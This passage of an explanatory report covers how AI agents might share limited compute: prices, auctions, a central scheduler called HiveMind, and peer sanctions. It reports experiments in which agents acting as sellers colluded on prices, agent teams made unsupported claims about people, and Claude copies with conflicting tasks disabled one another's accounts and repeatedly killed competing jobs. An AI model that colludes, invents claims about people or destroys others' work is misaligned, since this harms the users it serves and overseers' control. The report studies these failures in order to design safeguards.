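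Prices give users a reason not to exaggerate their needs, because they have to pay for what they claim. In the retry example, a charge on every request, answered or not, would keep each agent at 10 requests a minute if the charge were at least 89 percent of what an answer is worth. Unlike a laboratory fine, the charge doesn't destroy money, and the operator could return it to the users in equal shares. SourceHut's puzzle also discourages overuse, but it uses up computing power that benefits nobody.

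If nobody knows the right price in advance, an auction could help to find it. Nadia's agent would presumably bid more than Omar's for the same tokens, unless Omar had a larger budget. But bidding agents might coordinate to keep the price low, as agents playing sellers have done to keep prices up, and this would bring back the excess demand. In pricing games that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents played competing sellers, and those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a channel, agents matched one another's public prices to the penny.

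*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues for putting guardrails against such problems in place before agents begin to trade, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can intervene. None of the experiments described here auctioned compute to agents, so it isn't clear whether an auction would work better than a simple quota or a lead.

### Central scheduling

A scheduler can prevent congestion without knowing what each request is worth. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe one in *HIVEMIND*. They built it after running 11 coding agents on a single API key, when three of the agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers think all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart, because the service had enough total capacity.

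HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It holds requests until there is room for them and retries any that fail. When responses are fast, it gradually raises the number of requests allowed at once, and it halves that number after an error. It also gives each agent a token limit. The table shows the share of agents that failed in tests with a simulated provider.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
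|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

In the scenarios where agents had failed, HiveMind cut the tokens wasted on failed agents by 48 to 100 percent. Runs took longer, mainly because agents kept working instead of failing.

Retrying failed requests mattered most. When the researchers repeated the 11-agent scenario without retries, 64 percent of the agents failed, compared with none when they used the full system. In the main test of the same scenario, 18 percent had failed with the full system, but that is only two agents, so the difference between the two full-system results could easily be chance.

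These tests exaggerate the benefit of central control if real agents can handle a refusal themselves. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from. Agyemang and colleagues did not test agents that each retry after a random delay. They argue that agents retrying separately would all retry at the same time and exceed the limit again. Random delays would reduce that risk, though an agent could still gain by choosing a shorter delay than the others. Tests on two real model servers showed only that HiveMind adds little delay, because every agent there succeeded without it.

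A scheduler also can't determine whether Nadia's tests matter more than Viktor's experiments. HiveMind lets users mark tasks as critical, but if there is no penalty for doing so, every user has a reason to mark everything critical. A lead can read the users' explanations and ask questions, but it depends on honest answers. In another part of *Worse Together*, where agents arranged group meals and trips, more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained an unsupported claim about a person.

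### What peer sanctions would need

None of the shared-compute experiments described in this section let agents fine one another. In Kumar and colleagues' game, agents had no work to do and could only choose how much to take from an abstract pool of tokens. It is therefore unknown whether peer sanctions would reduce waste among agents with real jobs.

Peer sanctions make the most sense where nobody can impose a quota. Reid and colleagues distinguish agent systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations govern under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs both the agents and the cluster can limit each agent's use. Several companies sharing a service could agree to fine one another, but they could also agree on a scheduler. On the open internet there may be no operator that everyone accepts, and SourceHut's experience shows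 how hard it is even to tell users apart there.

Sanctioning therefore first requires a way to tell who did what. The cluster in *Worse Together* provides this with a dashboard that shows who owns each job and how much it has spent, and a log that names anyone who cancels a job. SourceHut asked operators to identify their software and provide an email address, but an operator who wants to avoid blame can ignore the request. When SourceHut blocked whole cloud networks, it punished many users who had done nothing wrong, much as players at Indiana punished innocent people when they guessed who had fined them.

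An agent's identity also has to last, because a fine does little to deter an agent that can return the next day under a new name, or whose user can start a new copy with a clean record. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. Until such standards exist, attaching fines to a paying account would be safer, as long as opening a new account costs more than the fine.

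A penalty must also reach someone who can change the agent's behavior. An agent has no earnings, and a fine in a log it never reads can't affect what it does. The fine could reduce the user's token allowance for the next day, and both the user and the agent could receive a message describing what the agent had done wrong. People in the grid experiments slowed down after a fine only when the group could also talk. Agents that never act, like most of those in the sixteen-agent Sonnet 5 teams, wouldn't cut back after a fine or impose one, so their users would have to respond for them.

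If confiscated tokens disappear, the group loses both the fee and the fine, as in most laboratory games. The group loses very little if the tokens return to the pool, but punishers then gain from each fine and have a reason to accuse frugal users. Limiting fines to documented use above an agreed quota would mostly remove that temptation, as the public limit did in Casari and Plott's experiment.

Rate limits look like the most promising place to try peer sanctioning. In the retry example, one agent that sends 50 requests a minute gains 24 answers a minute, while each of the other nine loses about three. If a peer gives up five answers to impose a fine that makes the agent go back to 10 requests a minute, the peer recovers those answers within two minutes. Each of the nine would still do better if another agent imposed the fine, so the group would need to agree on whose turn it is to do so.

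Retaliation may be the hardest risk to control. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly killed competing work. With the Mythos 5 model, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

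Those agents had root access (full control of the machine) and instructions they could not all carry out, so the experiment is a severe test. In many of the runs where they agreed on a truce, they also explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. Still, an agent that mistakes a fine for sabotage could do far more damage than the overuse did. A group that wants to try fines should first remove every agent's power to cancel other users' jobs, and let a person review disputed fines before they take effect.
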